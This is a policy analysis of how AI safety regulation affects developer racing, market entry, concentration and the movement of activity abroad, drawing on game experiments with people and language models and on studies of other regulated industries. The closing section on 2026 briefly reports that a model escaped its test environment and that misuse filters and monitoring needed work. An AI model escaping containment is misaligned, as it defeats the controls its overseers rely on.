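Language models can play many more games than people can, at little cost. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025). In each game, three copies of the same model played a user, a developer and a regulator. The user decided whether to adopt the AI system, the developer whether to make it safe, and the regulator whether to be strict.

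If the user adopts the system, the developer earns 4 units. It loses 0.5 of them if it pays for safety, or 1.5 if a strict regulator punishes it for being unsafe. A developer interested only in money should therefore choose safety if it thinks the chance of a strict regulator is above one in three.

Buscemi and colleagues varied the cost of regulating, the regulator's reward for catching an unsafe developer, and the harm that unsafe AI did to users. They also varied whether users knew the regulator's reputation and whether the game lasted one round or ten.

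The answers depended heavily on the model. In one-round games where users knew the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o tended towards adoption, safe development and strict regulation, while Mistral Large tended towards the opposite on all three. In ten-round games, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Regulators played by GPT-4o were generally stricter when the reward for catching unsafe developers was higher, but the developers it played did not consistently become safer in response.

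Each game had only one developer, so there was no race, and the experiment could not measure whether regulation slows a race or makes developers leave it. Buscemi and colleagues note that real companies might relocate to avoid burdensome rules, an option their game did not allow.

### Paid volunteers in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people recruited online play companies in a race, each against one rival. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, but players did not know when it would end. The player in front at the end won 100 points. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds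 in which they had chosen the unsafe option.

The experiment set the maximum probability of that loss at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The risk resembles a penalty for reckless winners, though no regulator took part. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent barely changed how often people chose to be unsafe, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis.

This is surprising given the stakes. In a nine-round race, two players who were always safe would each expect 59 points. Two who were always unsafe would each expect about 27 points if the maximum risk of losing everything was 60 per cent, and only 7 if it was 90 per cent. But the temptation to be unsafe was strong, because even at the 90 per cent maximum, a player could win the whole prize with one unsafe round against a rival that stayed safe, at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything.

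A rival's behaviour mattered more than the penalty. For a player who was level with their rival and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafely. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this was weaker. A rule that slowed only one company might therefore push it to take more risks in work the rule did not cover. These patterns come from exploratory analysis and do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

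The players were individuals in a short online game, not companies with boards and investors. Nobody could leave the race or move outside the rules, and a disaster hurt only the winner. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments test monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and each model's behaviour varied much less than people's. In races among three to five copies of OpenAI's models, adding players did not consistently make the models more or less safe, so these results do not show whether a smaller field is safer.

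Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models may do better. Framing the same game with a different story changed Qwen's share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. An experimenter using such a model to test a regulation could easily mistake the wording's effect for the regulation's.

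## Other regulated industries: entry, exit and concentration

Economists have measured how the number of firms in other industries changed after firms had to pay to comply with environmental, safety and disclosure rules. None of these rules capped how fast a firm could work, so the results are more relevant to concentration than to speed. To show that a rule reduced the number of firms, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar firms that the rule did not cover, and those are often as hard to find as they are in AI.

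### Cement plants and the cost of entry

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required every cement plant with significant emissions to have an operating permit, which industry sources expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. Anyone building a new plant also had to complete an extra environmental certification, at a further $5 million to $10 million. The government took 12 years to finalise its limits on the newly covered pollutants, so the cost of making a ton of cement did not change in the meantime. The added cost was therefore almost entirely fixed, and it was higher for newcomers.

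Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, compared the American cement industry before and after the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, using data from 1980 to 1999. Cement is expensive to transport, so a few producers share each regional market. Ryan modelled firms that choose when to enter, expand or leave, then estimated the costs that best explained what real firms did. He found that the average cost of entering a market rose by 22 per cent, from $183 million to $223 million, while other costs stayed about the same.

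Ryan counts 15 entries before 1990 and four after, while exits fell from 51 to six. The amendments therefore protected existing producers from new competition rather than driving them out. In Ryan's estimates, existing producers gained from the change, while cement buyers and potential entrants lost. The total loss was between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. A conventional estimate that counts only compliance costs would have shown existing producers losing money.

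The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The estimated rise in entry costs, about $41 million, is at least four times what industry sources expected certification to cost, and the margin of error includes a rise of only a few million. Ryan infers costs from firms' behaviour, so anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 would look like a higher entry cost. The fall in exits also has another likely cause, since the 38 per cent drop in the real price of cement between 1980 and 1990 probably explains many of the earlier closures.

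### Medical devices after lighter approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need approval supported by clinical evidence. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that a device is equivalent to an existing one, and makers of most Class I devices only have to register their facilities. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the Class III process cost $75 million on average. The Class II process cost $24 million and delayed sales by ten months.

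The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a less strictly regulated class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the types that moved with similar types that did not. This comparison is stronger than Ryan's because it covers both groups over the same years, and companies could not easily predict which types would move or when. However, it measures the effect of loosening a rule, and tightening one might not have the opposite effect.

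After 12 moves from Class III to Class II, the number of new firms submitting devices rose by 600 per cent, from one a decade for each device type to about seven. Established device makers also expanded into these types much more often. Submissions rose by about 850 per cent among the firms with the least experience of FDA approval and by about 50 per cent among those with the most, so strict approval had mainly kept out firms with little experience of it.

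Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on entry than moving them from Class III to Class II. After the moves to Class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72 per cent, but there was no clear change among established makers. Prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent, although Rogers could link only 15 of the 56 device types to such procedures. When human coders, rather than a language model, made the links, the fall was about 13 per cent. The moves from Class III to Class II left prices almost unchanged.

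Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries and deaths after the moves from Class III to Class II, but the preferred comparison suggests more hospitalisations. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* described these results, as reported in an earlier version of the paper, as mixed and somewhat noisy. After the moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent.

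Rogers attributes this improvement in safety to liability. A company sued over a Class II device could defend itself by showing that it had complied with the rules, but it lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Safety improved more at large firms, which have more to lose in court. A 2015 move that left liability unchanged brought no improvement.

After a move from Class III to Class II, device types less than about 30 years old tended to have a larger share of serious incidents, and older types a smaller one. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. The FDA chose to reclassify types it already considered relatively safe, so the results do not show what lighter approval would do for the most dangerous devices.

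### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how firms use personal data, and regulators can fine violators up to 4 per cent of their global revenue. It covers any firm that targets people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, so it is hard to find an unaffected group for comparison.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the average website had cut its suppliers by 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites mostly kept the large suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time.

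Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index for all suppliers rose from 146 to 171, and Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase. Both companies lost websites too, but smaller suppliers lost proportionally more. Concentration rose by a similar amount on sites with and without tools for asking visitors' consent, so the websites' own choice of business partners probably caused the increase.

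By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and the overall concentration index had returned to their earlier levels, but advertising was still 6.3 per cent more concentrated. European regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, and websites may have complied less strictly when no penalties came. Supplier use had also been growing for years, which could hide a lasting effect. The change in the first week is therefore the most reliable result, but it shows only a brief rise in concentration. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so they could not tell whether the larger suppliers used their position to charge more.

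The GDPR may have had a larger effect on mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47 per cent. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 per cent of usage. The fall in entry mattered more, because the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged good ideas as well as weak ones.

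The gain in privacy was modest. Before the law, about 50 per cent of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts. Afterwards about 44 per cent did, and part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that Google caused most of the exits by clearing out old and low-quality apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out Google's policy changes on the grounds that they came well before the law or long after it, but the Oxford researchers say this overlooked the purge. Janßen and colleagues also argue that the apps that disappeared had received few updates and were more likely to request sensitive permissions, but a purge of neglected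 apps without privacy policies would have removed the same apps.

The evidence on entry is stronger because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, which a purge by Google cannot explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in 11 had chosen not to launch a finished app because of the law, and one in seven had withdrawn one. The law therefore probably reduced entry and caused some exits, but fewer than the estimated third of all apps.

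### Rules that start at a certain size

Many rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges apply only above a threshold of public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) looked for companies that kept their float just below such thresholds. If a rule is expensive, some companies will give up growth to stay under the threshold, so they will cluster just below it, where the number of companies would otherwise change smoothly. The amount of growth they give up indicates how much they want to avoid the rule.

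Ewens and colleagues found more companies just below several regulatory thresholds than in the years before the rules existed. They estimate that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company 4.1 per cent of its market value. These costs discouraged private companies from listing more than they pushed listed companies to delist, probably because listed companies have already paid some of the costs and cannot recover them, according to a summary from the Cato Institute. But regulation explains only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

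*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* casts doubt on how large these costs are. It examines the $75 million threshold in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts and audits. The threshold applies to a company's public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. After the law passed, companies clustered only modestly below the threshold, and from 2010 to 2015 the clustering almost vanished. However, according to the study, clustering alone cannot measure compliance costs, because nobody can observe how much it costs a company to hold its float down.

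Thresholds also affect how the burden varies with firm size across the whole economy. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that firms spent an average of 1.3 to 3.3 per cent of their wage bill on work required by regulation from 2002 to 2014, depending on the measure. Mid-sized firms bore the heaviest burden. In the journal version, Trebbi and Zhang find that firms with about 500 employees spent 47 per cent more, as a share of wages, than the smallest firms. They also spent 18 per cent more than large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, which lists fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement as possible reasons.

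If the smallest firms' share is set at 100, medium-sized firms' share is 147 and large firms' is about 125. Fixed costs explain why the share falls from medium to large firms, and exemptions can explain why it is low for small ones. But the study describes the burden on existing firms and does not isolate the effect of any rule. It also cannot count firms that never opened because compliance would have cost too much.

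### Which rules shrank the field

| Rule | When a firm pays | Effect on entry | Effect on existing firms | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act amendments, cement (Ryan) | Mostly before opening a plant | Large fall | No sign that it drove them out | Weaker |
| Class III device approval (Rogers) | Before the first sale | Strict approval kept many out | Also kept established makers out | Prices did not change when it was relaxed |
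| Class II device approval (Rogers) | Before the first sale | Smaller effect | No clear effect | Stronger when it was relaxed |
| GDPR, mobile apps (Janßen and colleagues) | At launch and while operating | Probably a large fall | Some left, but how many is disputed | Not measured |
| GDPR, website suppliers (Johnson and colleagues) | While operating | Not measured | Lost websites at first, the small ones most | Weaker for some months, longer in advertising |
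| Rules for listed companies (Ewens and colleagues) | On listing or crossing a threshold | Slightly fewer listings | Some stayed small | Not measured |

Rules reduced entry most clearly when firms had to pay before they could earn anything. Existing firms mostly stayed because they had already spent the money a newcomer would have to spend. Mobile apps were the main exception, since many earned very little and their owners could abandon them cheaply.

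Thresholds for listed companies had little effect on the number of firms, but some companies gave up growth to avoid the rules. This was less harmful than losing competitors would have been.

Competition depended on whether new firms could still enter. It weakened in cement, where entry became harder, and strengthened when the FDA made it easier to sell Class II devices. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, more firms entered but prices did not fall.

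### How frontier AI differs

Entering frontier AI is already very expensive without regulation, which weakens the comparison with cement. Ryan's 22 per cent rise in entry costs was enough to deter most newcomers. The Future Society put the capital needed for a model trained with 10^26 operations at €1.99 billion, so a 22 per cent rise would be about €440 million. By contrast, even the most thorough audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes would cost several million dollars a year. Leading developers also face a much lighter burden than the 4.1 per cent borne by the median listed company. A $5 million annual audit, paid forever and discounted at 10 per cent, has a present value of $50 million. That is 4.1 per cent of the value of a company worth $1.2 billion, so only developers worth less than that would face a heavier burden.

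The findings on approval delays become more relevant because AI developers compete to be first. Suppose three developers are level and one has to wait ten months, the average delay for a Class II device. On Gan's figure for the value of an early lead, its chance of winning falls from 33 to 19 per cent. An inexperienced developer that took longer than its rivals to get a licence could therefore lose most of its reason to enter, even if the application was cheap.

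The potential reward for leading in AI also makes developers less likely to leave. An app that earned a few hundred dollars a year was not worth the cost of compliance, but investors in frontier AI accept enormous losses for a chance to lead. Developers are also unlikely to copy the listed companies that stayed below a threshold, because keeping their revenue low would mean giving up that chance.

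If a developer did leave, concentration would rise far more than in the industries with many firms. Five developers with equal shares have a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 2,000. If one leaves and the others share its customers equally, the index rises to 2,500. That 500-point increase is 20 times what Johnson and colleagues found among website suppliers, and five times the 100 points at which American regulators begin to scrutinise a merger.

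Safety regulation is more likely to keep out a new developer than to drive out an existing one. Keeping out a fourth developer makes the race safer in Gan's model and more dangerous in Polborn's.

Less competition could also make the remaining developers more cautious by giving them more to lose. In Gan's model, if ordinary business value rose by a fifth and the prize for winning stayed the same, the benefit needed to justify a month's delay would fall from 8.3 to 7.6 per cent. But leading would probably also be worth more in a less competitive market, and if the prize rose by a fifth too, the benefit needed would stay at 8.3 per cent.

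The behaviour of websites after the GDPR suggests that customers may choose a large supplier because they think it is legally safer, an effect that estimates of developers' compliance spending leave out. The state AI laws place their main duties on developers, so a hospital or bank has little legal reason to avoid a small one. A law that also penalised customers for using a non-compliant model could give Google or OpenAI the kind of advantage that Google's advertising business had in 2018. Government approval that only some developers could obtain might do the same.

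Rogers's safety results offer little support for lighter rules on frontier AI. Relaxing Class III approval made devices less safe when the device type was under 30 years old, and large language models are much younger than that. The safety gains in Class I devices also depended on firms being able to pay for the harm they caused, and no AI developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The liability result may still matter for AI law, because developers who could use compliance as a defence in court might have less reason to go beyond the minimum requirements.

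## Other regulated activities: movement to firms and countries outside the rules

Suppose a rule cuts an activity at home by 100 units and causes the same activity abroad to rise by 40 units. The leakage rate is 40 per cent and the net cut is 60 units. Harm falls by less if each unit does more harm abroad than at home. If it does k times as much, the fall in harm is equivalent to cutting 100 − 40k units at home, so the rule reduces total harm only if k is below 2.5. With leakage at 80 per cent, k would have to be below 1.25.

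### Mortgages and less regulated lenders

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators made banks hold more capital, supervised them more closely and sued some of them over past lending. Shadow banks, which lend money without taking deposits, escaped most of the new rules. According to Piskorski's *Fintech and Shadow Banking*, their share of new home loans rose from about 25 per cent in 2007 to more than 50 per cent in 2017.

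Online lending grew in the same years, so regulation may have contributed little to shadow banks' rising share. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) separates the two causes by comparing counties. The new rules affected some banks more than others, and a county was more exposed if those banks had made more of its loans in 2008. Banks cut back most in the most exposed counties, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In the study's model of the market, regulation accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in shadow banks and technology for about 30 per cent. Regulation would therefore account for about 15 points of a 25-percentage-point rise.

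The county comparisons are less precise than that figure suggests. In slides on an early version, Buchak and colleagues report that shadow banks gained 6.5 percentage points more market share in a county with average exposure to lawsuits than in a county with none. The estimate fell to 2.3 points when they also accounted for big banks' share of the county's lending.

Neither figure is a leakage rate, because neither shows how much of the banks' lost lending shadow banks replaced. A later model by the same economists allows a rough estimate. In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018), raising banks' capital requirement to 9 per cent would cut bank lending by 25 per cent but total mortgage lending by only 10 per cent. Banks made a little over half of the loans in the markets studied. If they made 52 of every 100 loans, they would make 13 fewer and other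 lenders would make three more, a leakage rate of 23 per cent.

A much larger change would happen inside the banks. They would sell most of their loans to investors, as shadow banks do, so the amount they lent and kept on their own books would fall by 88 per cent. A rule aimed at one way of doing business can lead firms to do the same business another way, without the business moving to other firms or countries.

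Shadow banks also gained market share only where they could easily sell the loans they made. Government-sponsored companies buy mortgages up to a certain size, and lenders mostly have to keep larger ones, called jumbo loans. Banks' share of the smaller loans fell from just under 70 per cent in 2007 to about 40 per cent in 2016, but they kept about 80 per cent or more of the jumbo market. At the size limit, their share jumps from roughly 55 to 80 per cent. The likely cause is that shadow banks cannot hold many loans themselves, since any preference for banks among richer customers would not change suddenly at the limit.

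The loans that moved were only slightly more likely to default, but the lenders making them were more fragile. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, finds that nonbank lenders have fewer financial resources than banks and depend on short-term funding that may become unavailable in a downturn. The shift lasted, and nonbanks made 66.4 per cent of mortgages in the first quarter of 2025 (Ivey, 2025, *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q*).

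Other kinds of lending show a similar pattern. Seru (2019), in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, cites research in which shadow banks' share of funding for large corporate loans rose from about 20 per cent in 1992 to 70 per cent in 2014. They stepped in most for the loans that required banks to hold the most capital.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners compete by computer to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. China had more of the computing power used for mining than any other country until its government cracked down in June 2021 and banned mining outright in September. Worldwide mining power roughly halved between May and early July, then returned to about its earlier peak by the end of the year.

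Much of the activity went to the United States, which had 37.84 per cent of the world's mining power by January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). China was second with 21.11 per cent, which the Centre attributes to covert mining.

China's recorded bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped to 30.47 exahashes (about 30 billion billion guesses) per second, according to Forkast, a digital-asset news site. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. They more likely used overseas proxies to hide their location until they thought it was safe, an explanation reported in the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*.

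However, many machines did stop. The worldwide total is calculated from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, so it would not have halved if miners had only used proxies to hide their locations.

Comparing the total before and after the ban gives a leakage rate of nearly 100 per cent within about six months. That is probably too high, because the price of Bitcoin reached a record in November 2021 and would have attracted new machines anyway. The recovered total also includes miners who stayed in China and evaded the ban there.

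Few industries can move as easily as cryptocurrency mining. A mining machine fits in a shipping container, runs unattended wherever electricity is cheap, and produces coins that sell for the same price everywhere.

### Cement imports and charges at the border

Although cement plants cannot move, their customers can buy from plants abroad. Imports have exceeded 20 per cent of the American market, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* If the government charged American plants for their carbon emissions, the plants would raise their prices and some buyers would switch to foreign cement. Foreign plants would then make more cement and emit more carbon.

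Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, simulated several carbon policies for the American cement industry. They find that leakage, the rise in foreign emissions as production moves abroad, offsets part of the cut in American emissions. A carbon charge also further reduces cement output, which is already low because the few producers in each region sell less, at higher prices, than they would in a competitive market. Together, the two effects can make a charge equal to the full damage from carbon leave society worse off than no charge.

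The government can reduce leakage by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their cement, or by using production subsidies to return part of the cost to domestic plants, as Fowlie and colleagues describe. In the opening example, a border charge that cut leakage from 40 units to 10 would raise the net reduction from 60 to 90. But the charge would apply only to cement that entered the United States, so foreign plants could still take customers in other countries from American exporters.

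These results are predictions from a model of the industry's costs, because the United States had no national carbon price to study. They are useful for AI policy because they distinguish where a product is made from where it is sold. A law that applies to every AI model sold in a market, wherever the developer trained it, works much like a border charge.

### Stem cell research and federal money

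In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use newer lines with non-federal money.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effect by counting citations to 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. They compared these with citations to important papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. They then compared American authors with authors elsewhere.

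| Period | American stem cell output, compared with what foreign output and the control field would predict |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The drop in 2001 began before the policy could have affected many publications, and Furman and colleagues link it to uncertainty after the 2000 election.

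These figures compare the United States with other countries, so they could reflect lost American research, extra foreign research or both. A relative fall of 41 per cent would appear if American output fell by 41 per cent and foreign output stayed the same, or if American output fell by 20 per cent and foreign output rose by 35 per cent. In the main regression, stem cell research outside the United States did not grow significantly faster than research on RNA interference. Most of the missing American work therefore probably did not reappear abroad, at least in the first few years.

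The recovery came mostly from researchers with other options. Scientists at elite universities almost fully recovered, which Furman and colleagues attribute to new sources of funding. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors were also less affected than papers by Americans alone. The restriction therefore did the most harm to scientists with less money and fewer contacts. But the policy only withheld money, and a ban on the research itself might have driven more scientists abroad.

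### Blocks on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April after OpenAI responded to them. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 per cent over the first two business days after the block.

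That result has not held up well. It applied only to software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change. The two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced the paper in 2024. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and finds no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the block, perhaps because they stopped relying on ChatGPT's faulty answers.

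Both papers report that Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index. Use of Tor bridges, a tool for getting around internet blocks, was about 9 per cent higher over the week. Searches do not prove that people regained access, and many employers prohibit such tools. Programmers could also use AI products that the authority had not blocked, such as GitHub Copilot.

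People also seem to get around longer restrictions. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and some other countries. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained software to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had edited, using signs such as the overuse of "delve". They applied it to preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. By August 2023, about 12.6 per cent showed signs of ChatGPT use, and the rate was 7.7 per cent higher in countries without legal access.

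The software wrongly flagged 2 to 4.5 per cent of preprints written before ChatGPT existed, but its error rates were similar in both groups of countries. A more serious problem is that scientists who do not work in English have more reason to use ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language and still found more use in those with restrictions. However, over 80 per cent of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the result is largely about one country. The restrictions did not keep use low, but use might have been higher still without them.

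Individuals could get around Italy's block within a day, but OpenAI could not openly sell to Italians until it had satisfied the authority. A rule on access may therefore influence a supplier that wants to sell legally, even when it barely restrains users.

### Rules that spread beyond their borders

Strict rules can also raise standards in places they do not cover. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because companies that want to sell in the European Union sometimes adopt its rules everywhere. Bradford argues that it happens when a market is large, its regulators are capable and strict, its customers cannot easily go elsewhere, and making different versions for different places is expensive.

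To illustrate the last condition, suppose following a European rule costs a company 50 cents a year for each of its 100 million customers elsewhere, or $50 million. If a separate version for Europe costs $80 million a year, the company will follow the rule worldwide. If a $2 million location setting is enough, it will make two versions. A company can also leave Europe if complying there costs more than it earns there.

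Real cases fit both predictions. The EU passed a law in 2022 requiring phones to have a standard charging port, and Apple switched its new iPhones to that port worldwide the following year. Making two models would have cost more. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it would extend the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its consumer customers everywhere.

Other companies kept the effect of European rules inside Europe. Facebook changed its terms in 2018 so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would no longer have contracts with its Irish company, which put them outside the new law. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple allowed them on iPhones only in the EU. These examples show that the Brussels effect occurs in some cases but not others, but they don't show how common it is.

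Lawmakers can also spread a rule by copying it. Brazil modelled its data protection law on the EU's, and New York and Illinois adopted most of California's definitions for frontier developers. Copying reduces displacement because it leaves companies fewer unregulated places to go.

For AI, the cost of a second version depends on the kind of rule. The most expensive training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer would probably not train a separate model for one market. A rule about how developers train or test models could therefore spread to other markets. A rule about which features are available is easy to confine to one place. A waiting period before release is too, because a developer can release the model elsewhere first.

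### What makes activity move, and where AI fits

Activity moved fastest when the equipment was easy to transport, as in Bitcoin mining, or when users needed only an internet connection, as with ChatGPT. Mortgage lending moved over several years, and only where other lenders could sell the same product. Stem cell research depended on laboratories and trained people, and the Americans who continued mostly relied on new funding or foreign partners. For cement, the model predicts leakage because foreign producers can ship to the same customers, and it predicts less leakage with a border charge.

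The table applies these conditions to AI. The placements are judgements, because none of the studies covers frontier developers.

| Activity | How easily can equipment move? | Can customers be served from anywhere? | How strong are border measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Slowly; chips are portable, but large data centres need buildings and power | Yes, since a developer can copy the finished model to another country | Moderate; the US controls chip exports, and some laws cover foreign-trained models sold locally |
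| Release of a closed model | Easily; servers abroad can answer requests | Mostly, though large customers want legal contracts | Moderate for a developer that needs local sales |
| Release of an open-weight model | Almost nothing has to move | Yes, since anyone can download a copy | Very weak after release |
| AI use | Very easily; a user needs a connection or a downloaded model | Yes | Weak for individuals, stronger for employers |

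Bitcoin mining and AI training both use specialised chips, but a mining machine is useful on its own, while a frontier training run needs a very large number of chips with fast connections between them. A developer can rent this capacity abroad without moving its staff, but only if somebody has already built it.

Moving would also cost far more than complying with most rules. If Anthropic's chips stood idle for a month during a move, the company would waste about $3.3 billion at its recent rate of spending. But a month's delay that rivals did not share could cost a leading developer even more, so moving could be worth the cost if it avoided repeated delays.

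A developer could avoid the rule by relocating only if the rule depended on where training happened. If it applied to every model sold in the market, as a border charge applies to imported cement, the developer would also have to give up its sales there. Rules on use are much easier to avoid. A limit on open-weight models would have to take effect before release, because no government can recall the copies afterwards.

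The mortgage case suggests that activity can also move outside a rule without any firm relocating, because customers can switch to a supplier that the rule already doesn't cover. They will switch more readily if its product is nearly as good. For AI, leakage through customers therefore depends on how far the best uncovered models are behind the frontier, and a rule that delays covered developers narrows that gap.

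## What AI developers have done under the first safety laws

Two leading developers slowed their work in the second half of 2026, and both cited the danger of their own models, not a legal duty. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026, so there are 16 months of evidence from Europe and 11 from California. That evidence covers about five companies, all of which kept raising their spending. Because they all came under the rules at the same time, there is no comparison group to show what they would have done without the laws.

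### Time between releases

Anthropic's release pace is the easiest to measure, because the company has replaced its strongest model at fairly regular intervals. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. After SB 53 took effect, it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, gave a limited group access to Mythos in April, and released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. The average gap between these models fell from about 13 weeks up to November 2025 to about 10 weeks afterwards.

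Seven dates are not much evidence, and the averages would change if they included cheaper models. Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing fourfold a year, so the gaps might have shrunk even more without the law. Still, if the law had slowed the company by months, the delay would be visible in these dates, and none is visible up to September. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were still improving fast at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

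Kinniment and Shetty work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Outside testers also get little time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

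METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5. The model did so well that the tasks could not set an upper limit on its abilities. Based partly on evidence from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Testing periods had shortened before the new laws, and the laws have not reversed the trend. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but by 2025 companies were taking much less time. SB 53 sets no minimum testing time, and CSIS notes that it only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The reported 30-day federal review would give testers about twice as long as METR had.

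### What developers held back, and why

Companies or the government held back frontier work at least five times in 2026.

| When | What happened | Reason | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos | The model could find software vulnerabilities by itself | None |
| June | The federal government barred non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable | National security, the usual ground for export controls | Export-control directive |
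| August | OpenAI paused frontier training and slowed work on Astra, its next model | A model had escaped its test environment, and Astra might be dangerous in cyberattacks | None directly; OpenAI's own safety framework |
| Autumn | Anthropic postponed some releases and limited its staff's use of one model | Its filters against misuse and its monitoring needed work | None |
| November | Anthropic put off training its next model | Better security and alignment | None |

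Only the June directive had legal force, and it did not come from a safety law. The directive shows that a government can stop the sale of a frontier model within days, but American states have no power over exports.

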